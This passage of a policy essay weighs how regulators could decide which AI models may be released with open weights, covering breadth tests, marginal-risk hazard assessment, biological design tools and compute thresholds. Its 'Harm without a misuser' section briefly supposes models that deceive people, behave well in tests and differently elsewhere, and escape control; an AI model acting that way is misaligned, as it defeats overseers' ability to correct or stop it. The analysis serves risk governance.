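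The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, among other changes, but did not change the general-purpose definition. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm CMS, gives the definition in the same terms as before, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still lists 10^23 FLOP as the indicative threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests on 24 August.

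### Measuring breadth

A regulator could test breadth directly. The best-known attempts borrow from psychology, in particular the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into about ten broad abilities and more than 70 narrow ones. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use the theory to define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten equally weighted components, and a total score of 100% would mean that a model had reached that level.

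GPT-4 scored 27%, with zero on four of the ten components. Yet GPT-4 is a standard example of a general-purpose model, so a release rule with a cut-off at 50% would have left it in the open tier. A cut-off low enough to restrict GPT-4 would also restrict a model with full marks on three components and zero on the other seven, which would score 30%, even though GPT-4 had some ability in six. A single total mixes depth, or how well a model does something, with breadth, or how many kinds of things it can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the "Levels of AGI" framework by Morris and colleagues, which keeps the two separate. A tiered rule would need to do the same, perhaps by counting how many abilities reach a minimum level.

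Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, come closer to what a regulator needs. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, although it does not represent the Commission's position. They start from 14 cognitive abilities and choose four as the most relevant:

- attention and search;
- understanding and expressing ideas;
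- learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Evaluators would first exclude any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. They would then test the rest on questions from a collection of more than 16,000, each rated for how heavily it draws on each ability. A model's score for an ability is the difficulty at which it gets half the questions right. Evaluators leave out questions that demand more of another ability from this calculation, so that failing a hard logic puzzle doesn't lower a model's reading score. Burden and colleagues would like to tie the scale to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. They acknowledge that measuring this directly would be impractical at the highest levels, because it would require testing enormous numbers of people.

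Burden and colleagues leave the cut-off to policymakers, but they try several on existing models. The averages below come from their results.

| Model | Average score | Above 3.5 | Above 4.0 | Above 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.61 | No | No | No |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 3.68 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
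| Qwen 14B, distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They find that a cut-off between 3.0 and 3.5 may include too many models, and that 4.5 leaves only the very best. They suggest that 4.0 fits what experts intuitively call general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o's average of 3.90 is just below that cut-off, while a much smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 passes. The results also conflict with the AI Act's recitals, which say that a model with at least a billion parameters and enough training data should count as significantly general. The one-billion-parameter LLaMA model scores far below every cut-off.

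All the models in this trial were language models, and most had fairly even abilities, so different ways of averaging the scores made little difference. The scores mostly separate capable general models from weak ones. A transcription model would be excluded earlier, at the instruction check, because it cannot take flexible instructions. This suggests using the procedure in two parts, with the instruction check identifying narrow models and the score determining how capable a general model may be before its developer has to put it behind controlled access.

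Burden and colleagues also consider requiring a minimum score in at least three of the four areas. This allows for one weak area, but a developer could deliberately weaken a model in two areas to keep it in the open tier. A tiered rule would sometimes give developers a reason to seek low test scores, which they normally try to avoid.

### Specialised models that remain general

The hardest case for a criterion based on generality is probably a general language model that a developer has fine-tuned for one job. Suppose an insurer trains a general assistant to summarise claims and decline everything else. Its users see a narrow product, but the fine-tuning may have changed the weights only slightly. The model could still have much of its knowledge of programming, chemistry and persuasion, and further training can undo the refusals that keep users from reaching it.

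The European Commission recognises in its published answers about the Act that a model can be general-purpose even if its developer fine-tuned it to be particularly good at a specific task. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the insurer might use a thousandth of that.

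Aguirre would add the compute used to train the original model to that used for fine-tuning, so the insurer could not report only its own small contribution. For a distilled model, he would also count the training of the larger model that supplied the examples. However, these totals would not measure how much breadth the new model kept. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at changes in behaviour instead.

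Before a release decision, the evaluator would have to look beyond the model's advertised job. The evaluator could briefly train both the claims model and a model that had only learned to process claims on an unrelated task, such as writing software. If the claims model learned much faster, it probably kept a good deal of its earlier ability. Fine-tuning can damage old skills, so evaluators should test whether general ability remains rather than assume it does.

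A strict approach would make the open tier much smaller. Many specialised language tools start from a general model because that is cheaper and works better than starting from nothing. Narrow tasks can also require broad knowledge. Aguirre observes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough for the public. He also expects developers to build systems in between, for example by using half their computing power for general training and half for a specialty. A developer might sell such a model as a specialist, but publishing its weights would also give the public a general model.

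### Code and language interfaces

A coding model is narrow by subject, but a person who can run its code can use it for almost any task on a computer, such as analysing accounts, controlling a browser or training another model. Code counts as text under the EU test, so a large coding model would be presumed to be general-purpose. It would probably also do well in Burden and colleagues' four areas, since programming takes comprehension, abstraction and logic. Aguirre, by contrast, lists advanced coding assistants among his examples of Tool AI.

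How a model takes instructions may be a better guide to how general it is than the subject it covers. A small model that completes the current line of a program has a limited job. One that accepts a goal in plain English and writes whatever software the goal requires should count as general, even if it can't discuss history.

Language interfaces need similar care. A biologist might type a request for a protein that binds to a certain molecule. If a simple program converts the request into settings for a protein-design model, the interface adds almost nothing to the range of tasks the package can do. If a full chat model interprets the request and operates the design software, the published package contains a general-purpose model. The Commission's music example supports this distinction, since a model can take written prompts and sing lyrics without being general. A regulator would have to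 examine each part of a package separately, because a package labeled narrow might contain a general model.

### Testing for agents separately

Self-driving cars and trading bots show that a system can be autonomous without being general, since they act with little supervision but only within limited fields. It is less clear that developers can build a highly capable general model that nobody could use as an agent. Aguirre thinks this may be difficult, because pushing hard to increase autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two. He suggests training models with restricted planning ability, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about how to act. Both restrictions might fail once the weights are public.

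Even so, breadth tests are a poor substitute for agent tests. Burden and colleagues include planning and acting among their 14 abilities but not among the central four, so a model could improve a great deal as an agent without much change in its generality score. Much of the reason is that small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, its chance of success is p^20, where p is its chance of completing each step. At 90% per step, it finishes about 12% of such tasks, at 97% about 54%, and at 99% about 82%. The strongest of these models might score only modestly higher than the weakest on a question-and-answer test, but it could do far more work unsupervised.

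Testing the model inside a strong agent program would reveal the difference if evaluators set increasingly long tasks. They should also vary the subjects. A model that can manage a 20-step chemistry procedure but fails to book a trip is a narrow agent, and a rule that took "agent-capable" to mean "general" would put it in the open tier.

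## Drawing the line by what harm a model could enable

A transcription model and a model that predicts how a virus could escape immunity are both narrow, but publishing the virus model could do far more damage. Under a hazard-based criterion, a regulator sorts models by the serious harm they could help someone cause, regardless of how many tasks they perform. The regulator names a harm, works out how a model could contribute to it, tests whether the model gives real help, and compares that help with what people can already get elsewhere. Evaluators have to test the weights without a host's filters, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without those filters.

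### From a named harm to a decision

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides this kind of assessment into six steps, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats. It applies the steps to two uses of open models, finding software flaws and making sexual images of real people without their consent.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Sexual images without consent |
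|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws to exploit | Individuals make images of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Automated tools have found flaws for years | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting bugs | Online platforms take images down |
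| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Users fine-tune open models on specific people, with documented victims |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep up with the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

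They concluded that open models added little risk in the software case and considerable risk in the image case. The software conclusion dates from February 2024, and a regulator would have to reassess it for current models. Anthropic now blocks most cybersecurity work on the models it offers to the general public, which it would have little reason to do if they were no better than the older tools.

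### Marginal risk and its baseline

The fourth step is about marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. If R is the expected harm, then:

marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without the release)

How much harm a release adds depends heavily on what attackers could do without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people a year attempt some attack and 1% succeed, so two attacks succeed. If a newly published model raised the success rate to 1.5%, three would succeed, and the release would add one successful attack a year. But if attackers could already get most of the same help by tricking a hosted assistant, the success rate without the release might be 1.4%, and the release would add only 0.2 successful attacks a year. Publication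 might also tempt more people to try, which would raise that number.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, since users can often get round its safeguards too. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. One, for instance, showed that language models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was available on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues argue that none of the six studies, taken alone, demonstrates that open models increased the risk, though they don't call the studies wrong.

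Even a complete assessment would not settle whether to publish a model, because the six steps do not include weighing the added risk against the benefits. They also cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. This gap matters because unforeseen misuse was one of the better reasons for sorting models by breadth.

### The US government's conclusion in 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used marginal risk to decide whether the government should restrict open weights. President Biden had asked for the study in an executive order of October 2023, and 332 comments came in from the public. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

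- It is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
- It is greater for these models than for smaller AI models or other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above what people can already do with published models.

The last condition is there because nobody can recall published weights. But it could let risk build up through a series of releases that each add only a little. NTIA cautioned that the existence of one unsafe open model doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

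NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and promoting them. It chose monitoring because there was not enough evidence to show that restrictions were warranted or to rule out ever needing them. Under this plan, the government would collect evidence, track how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and prepare to act if the risks grew. NTIA recognized that the plan had a weakness, because researchers mostly study models that are already public and might find proof that a model was too dangerous to publish only after its publication.

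President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the evidence has also changed. NTIA believed that no model at the time gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, controlled studies and new tests suggest that AI systems can now give substantially more help than the internet, although larger studies still have to confirm this.

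NTIA's work covered dual-use foundation models, which the executive order defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, useful in many contexts, and very good at tasks that pose a serious risk. This definition left out the image generators in Kapoor and colleagues' example. NTIA's chapter on policy options, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, acknowledges that people make abusive sexual images with models far below the size threshold. The definition also left out most biological design tools, though NTIA thought that sufficiently capable ones "of any scale" belonged in the discussion.

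### Narrow models that can do serious harm

Those tools are the main reason to doubt a rule based on breadth. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had taken a drug-discovery model they normally used to find safe medicines and redirected it towards toxic molecules. Within hours it had proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known nerve agents. Nobody made any of the molecules, which would have been a separate and difficult job. But a rule that sorted models purely by breadth would put this model in the open tier, along with harmless ones such as chess programs.

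The developers of Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA sequences, published its weights but left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people, out of its training data. In effect, they chose what to leave out of the model by the harm it could enable. The exclusion protects people only as long as the missing knowledge is hard to restore. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises the possibility that general-purpose agents could help users restore abilities that developers have filtered out.

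Worrying tools of this kind are not rare. In September 2025 RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a risk index of AI-enabled biological tools. From more than 1,100 tools, they assessed 57 of the most advanced. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 Red (high concern) and 15 Amber (needing a closer look case by case). Some of the Red tools predict mutations that could help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the fully open share of high-concern tools at 61.5%, or eight of the 13.

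Accessibility counted towards a tool's rating, so a fair number of the Red tools would be expected to be open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports a more informative result from the index, which showed no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain. Developers were apparently not restricting access to the dangerous tools any more than to the harmless ones. Other protections were also rare. In a separate survey of 375 biological tools, cited in the safety report, only 3% had any safeguards.

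Controls designed for large language models mostly miss AI-enabled biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) points out that developers can build many of these tools with modest computing power and public data, so limits on advanced chips or training compute would have little effect.

Someone with skill and equipment still has to turn a computer design into a pathogen, which is one reason not to overstate the danger. Another is that AI-generated designs may not work, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND study, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", although Guerra was more worried about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about those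 drug companies keep private.

Differences in users' skill also complicate the argument against using breadth to draw the line. A specialised tool is mostly useful to people who already know what to ask and can judge the answer, whereas a general assistant can guide a beginner. The Frontier Model Forum reports that general-purpose agents can already choose and operate some biological tools in a basic way. A narrow model may therefore become more dangerous when a better general assistant comes out, even if the narrow model's weights stay the same. A regulator that tested the two models separately would miss this added risk.

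### Access to biological models in 2026

The most detailed recent plan for these tools, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), is voluntary. Written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it sorts tools into four levels of risk and allows more people to use a hosted tool than to download it.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
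|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Covers proteins or genomes from across life, with no laboratory validation | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Such users, if they have a reason to need it | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
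| 4. High | Learned from genomes of dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data to validate it | Such users, if they have a specific project that requires it | Such users, if they have a reason to need it |

Carter and Butchello treat breadth as one risk factor among several. A tool may belong at a higher level if it works across many organisms, was trained on new experimental data, or can produce designs unlike anything in nature. Yet they place a broad biological model at level 2, below a gene-therapy tool that probably works for only one kind of virus. They expect most tools to fall at the lower levels. Their division is finer than Toh and Jain's, which puts the whole field of biological design above the open tier.

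Some researchers would lose access under the plan. Checks on affiliation tend to favour people at rich, established institutions, and several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed asked for flexibility towards newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Hosting offsets some of this, because a biologist without powerful computers or programming skills can use a tool through a website but might not be able to use a file of weights.

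Governments have so far mostly regulated laboratory work. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal funding for the research it considers most dangerous. It covers projects that would create or modify a dangerous agent on the basis of computer work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models, unless an "entity of concern" is involved, such as a country the government distrusts. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

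A second US policy, of 5 November 2026, requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check the customer and the sequence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the duties fall on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on the developers of design tools. Good screening could still affect the decision to release a model, because it would reduce the marginal risk by making the model less useful to an attacker. However, AI can design harmful sequences that current screening tools could fail to recognise.

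The EU's approach also leaves most specialised tools alone. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes duties to assess and reduce biological risk that apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model that could only design viruses would presumably not count as general-purpose, so these duties would not apply to its provider.

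### Anthropic's position of July 2026

In late July 2026, while the US government was considering action against Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position, which was based on the harm a model could enable. He was responding to an industry letter defending open weights and to accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business. Anthropic denied ever having called for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". It argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

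Anthropic instead wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, covering cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means getting a model to act as people intend). It accepts that open models may be riskier, but wants tests to determine whether a particular model is. Amodei ranks misuse second among his concerns, after the danger that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the US, whether or not they publish them. He says misuse could favour attackers in biology, for example, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to produce and distribute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that he also called for tighter controls on advanced chips and large-scale distillation.

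Under this position, test results would decide whether a model could be released openly, regardless of how general or narrow it was. Which models would be tested depends on the meaning of "sufficiently capable". Amodei welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, such as those from start-ups and universities. If regulators measured capability by general performance, that exemption would cover many of the biological tools in RAND's index. Regulators would then need a separate trigger for specialised models, based on what the models do.

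### Five models under the two criteria

The table shows where five kinds of model would go if a regulator used only one criterion.

| Model | Sorted by generality | Sorted by hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Open | Open |
| Small chat model | Closed, unless the rule also requires competence | Open if it gives no real help with serious harm |
| Biological design model | Open | Closed if it would help someone make dangerous pathogens or toxins, otherwise open |
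| Specialised cyber model | Open if it only finds flaws; closed if it can write whatever software the user wants | Closed if it helps attackers much more than existing tools do |
| Broad model with hazardous knowledge removed | Closed | Open if the knowledge stays out after further training |

The criteria clearly give the same result only for the chess engine. Sorting by breadth alone would restrict a small chat model, giving up a cheap, private and adaptable tool for very little safety. Releasing the biological model would be a more serious mistake, because it could expose a great many people to harm.

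The cyber model is difficult under either rule. A regulator could argue at length about whether it is narrow, and a hazard test would show that the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. A host may struggle to tell the two groups apart because, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, looking for flaws in software is not in itself misuse. The decision would probably depend on whether defenders could repair the flaws faster than attackers could exploit them.

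The broad model with hazardous knowledge removed matters most to supporters of open release because it would keep most of a general assistant's value. Someone who favours the breadth rule could fairly object that evaluators can only rule out hazards they thought to look for. But that is a better reason for running more tests and leaving some margin for error than for permanently closing every capable general model.

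Hazard tests are also harder to carry out than tests of breadth. Carter and Butchello say that a good assessment needs people who understand how weapons programmes work, where they get stuck and who might attempt one. Many developers have no access to such people. A regulator can measure breadth with ordinary test questions and publish most of the results without showing anyone how to build a weapon.

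### Harm without a misuser

Misuse tests assume a person who wants to do harm, so they don't cover loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its users did not intend and people can't correct or stop it. A release rule has to account for AI takeover scenarios, although Kapoor and colleagues set them aside as speculative. For example, a developer might have removed all knowledge of pathogens and computer intrusion from the model in the last row of the table, yet the model could still make plans, deceive people and run software for weeks.

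A hazard list can include loss of control as a separate item. Biden's executive order named evasion of human oversight as a danger, and according to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI and Anthropic both listed loss of control in frameworks they published in 2026. Loss of control is hard to test for because evaluators have no attacker whose skills and resources they can specify, and comparing the model with a search engine is of little use. A model might also behave well in the tests and differently elsewhere, or its new owner might retrain it to pursue goals the evaluators never saw.

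Sorting models by breadth and autonomy is a crude way to handle the risk of a model escaping control, but it doesn't require predicting how a model will behave. A general model that can work alone for long periods goes into the closed tier. It could still escape control there, but its host has a chance to notice and shut it down.

### Combining breadth and hazard

The simplest combined rules use "and" or "or". Under an "and" rule, a regulator closes a model only if it is both general and hazardous. The executive order's definition and the EU's biological duties follow this pattern and largely miss dangerous narrow models. An "or" rule closes a model if it is either general or hazardous, similar to Toh and Jain's method of taking the highest tier on any axis. This rule would catch the dangerous biological model but would also close every general assistant, even one with all known hazards removed.

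A better combination would set a model's tier by hazard and use breadth to set how much evidence the developer must provide. A narrow model in a dangerous field would be tested for that field's hazards, even if it were small and came from a university. A transcription model would need hardly any testing. A competent general model would be tested for the full list of hazards, including loss of control, and would have to pass by a wider margin because evaluators are more likely to have overlooked something. Weak chat models could skip most of this. Carter and Butchello already do something similar within biology, where breadth can raise a tool's level but does not determine it on its own.

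This approach depends heavily on the quality of the tests. If evaluators have no trustworthy way to test for loss of control, a cautious regulator would keep the strongest general and agent-capable models closed for now. For those models, the result would be almost the same as sorting by generality, except that a developer could change it by producing better evidence.

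## Fixed thresholds in training compute, size and test scores

Hazard tests require experts, who are scarce, and no regulator could run the tests on every new release. Lawmakers therefore want an easy way to identify the models that need attention, and most of them have chosen training compute, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model.

### Why lawmakers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best first measure. More compute generally produces a more capable model, so a developer can't easily stay below a threshold without making its model worse. Developers know the figure before training starts, because they have to budget for a large run, whereas they can't test a model until it exists. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the compute costs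 roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26.

For most language models, developers can estimate training compute as C ≈ 6ND, from N parameters and D training tokens. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

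6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, which the same model would cross if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. For models that use only part of their network on each token, N should count only the parameters in use.

The European Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Either estimate may be off by up to 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model whose true total was slightly over 10^25.

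Outsiders can check these compute totals to some extent. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the model. Checking is harder when the developer owns its data centres, and the EU still relies largely on what companies declare. An open letter of November 2026, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urges the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute.

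### What the current lines do

| Rule | Line in FLOP | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
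| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Disclosure, risk management and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training, security and test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

None of these thresholds prohibits developers from publishing weights. The EU's comes closest, because the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

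The EU's threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones and so poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

California law treats publishing a model's weights as deploying it, because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The developer must therefore publish its transparency report by the time it releases the weights. The law's training compute total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework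 and follow it.

New York first planned a separate test based on training costs above $100 million but then adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both state laws face some political risk. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.

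The revoked federal order set a lower compute threshold for biology, at a thousandth of the general one. This was an early attempt to cover narrow models that could do serious harm. Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense. Specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to a great many developers. Data quality also often matters more to these tools than the amount of compute.

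### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU gives developers a modest reason to publish the weights of general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If such a model is free and open-source, its provider does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, write a guide for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based elsewhere. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because releasing weights reveals little about the data or how the provider handled copyright.

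To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights and describe the architecture and how to use the model. Anyone must be free to use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission rules out research-only licences and those that require large companies to get special permission, so Llama 2's licence would not qualify. The Commission does allow proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

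A developer may also verify the identity of people who download the model, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by nationality. This looks like the gated download in Toh and Jain's second tier. But the licence must let each recipient pass the model on, so the check wouldn't cover people who get the model from an earlier recipient.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, however open it is. Its provider has the same duties as the provider of a hosted model, but will find it harder in practice to reduce risks in copies it doesn't control.

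### When an exemption changes a developer's choice

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study how much such exemptions matter. One company, the generalist, has a general-purpose model that another, the specialist, may fine-tune for a particular field. A regulator first announces a threshold θ, between 0 and 1, for how open a model must be to qualify as open source, and a penalty p for models that fall short. The penalty represents the cost of the duties that an open model is exempt from. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

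Opening the model costs the generalist licensing revenue and takes work, but it brings a better reputation and moves hosting costs to users. The generalist meets the threshold, rather than closing the model completely, only if:

p > θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Here δ is the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the generalist's gain in reputation from an open model, and c is the cost of hosting. The model's performance is α₀ before the specialist's work and α₁ afterwards.

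With invented values of δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, c = 0.05, α₀ = 1 and α₁ = 1.2, the penalty must exceed 0.71 at θ = 0.5 and about 1.14 at θ = 0.8. If the penalty is 1, the generalist opens its model under the looser definition and closes it under the stricter one, so the regulator would reduce openness by choosing the stricter definition.

Raising the penalty helps only if it moves the developer past this boundary. Otherwise, the developer pays more and keeps the model closed, which leaves both companies worse off and the model no more open. If the penalty and the threshold are both too high, the developer may not release the model in any form.

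The model's initial performance makes a large difference. With α₀ = 0.1 and α₁ = 0.3, a penalty of about 0.16 is enough even at θ = 0.8. A well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off when the model is weak, because the specialist's improvements create more revenue to share, but when the model is strong, the rule mostly transfers money from the generalist to the specialist.

This suggests that owners of valuable models will rarely publish them to get the EU's exemption, since avoiding some paperwork is worth much less than the revenue from hosting. Above 10^25 FLOP, the exemption doesn't apply. However, Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness is generally good and leave out safety risks. Their θ measures how open a release is, so a regulator can't use their model to determine which capabilities are too dangerous to publish.

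### How a fixed line decays

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, so the models just below a fixed line become more capable every year. One way to measure this is Xiao, Cai and colleagues' *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They trained a series of small reference models and used them, together with existing open models, to estimate how test performance rises with size. They could then work out how many parameters a reference model would need to match any given model. Dividing that number by the model's actual size gives its capability density:

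ρ = N_effective / N_actual

A 7-billion-parameter model has a density of 2 if a reference model would need 14 billion parameters to match it. Among 29 open base models released since 2023, the highest density, measured on five common tests, doubled about every 3.3 months. One 2.4-billion-parameter model matched a 7-billion-parameter model released about four months earlier.

These figures can't be applied directly to a compute threshold, because they measure parameters. A developer that halves the parameter count N and doubles the number of training tokens D gets a smaller model for the same training compute, estimated as 6ND. The rate also depends on which tests and reference models are used, and newer models may have been trained on more of the test questions.

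Researchers at Epoch AI measured compute itself. In 2024 they estimated that the amount needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14. If the halving time is h months, a model trained with L FLOP performs, t months later, like one that would originally have needed:

L × 2^(t/h)

Over two years, the results for a model just below the EU's line are:

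| Halving time | Gain over two years | Original compute it would match |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8 months | 8 times | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 5 months | 28 times | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3.3 months, if compute fell as fast as parameters | 155 times | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |

The EU's threshold dates from 2023. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. A model trained today with compute just below the EU's threshold could therefore match one that would have needed 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023, which is over twice the American threshold.

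Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so more and more models also cross the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon do so, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but the Commission had not committed to a change. After the July 2026 amendments, the European Commission's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10^25 and requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

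It isn't clear whether the EU should raise or lower its training compute threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, the EU would have to lower the threshold to 1.25 × 10^24 operations after two years to keep it at the same level of ability. A developer reaches that by training a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, on 15 trillion tokens. The rule would then cover many more companies, including start-ups. Raising the threshold would keep the number of companies manageable but exempt increasingly capable models.

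California's law leans towards raising the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition so that it applies to models at the frontier. But the legislature found that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. For a rule about publishing weights, that possibility matters more than keeping up with the frontier, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better one comes out.

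Newer small models reason much better than older ones but don't seem to store many more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models. If recall had followed the densing law, models of a given size would have improved by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured gain was roughly a tenth of that and indistinguishable from zero. A limit on size might therefore restrict how much hazardous information a model can recall, though a user could partly compensate by giving it documents or a search tool.

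### Ability that the training total misses

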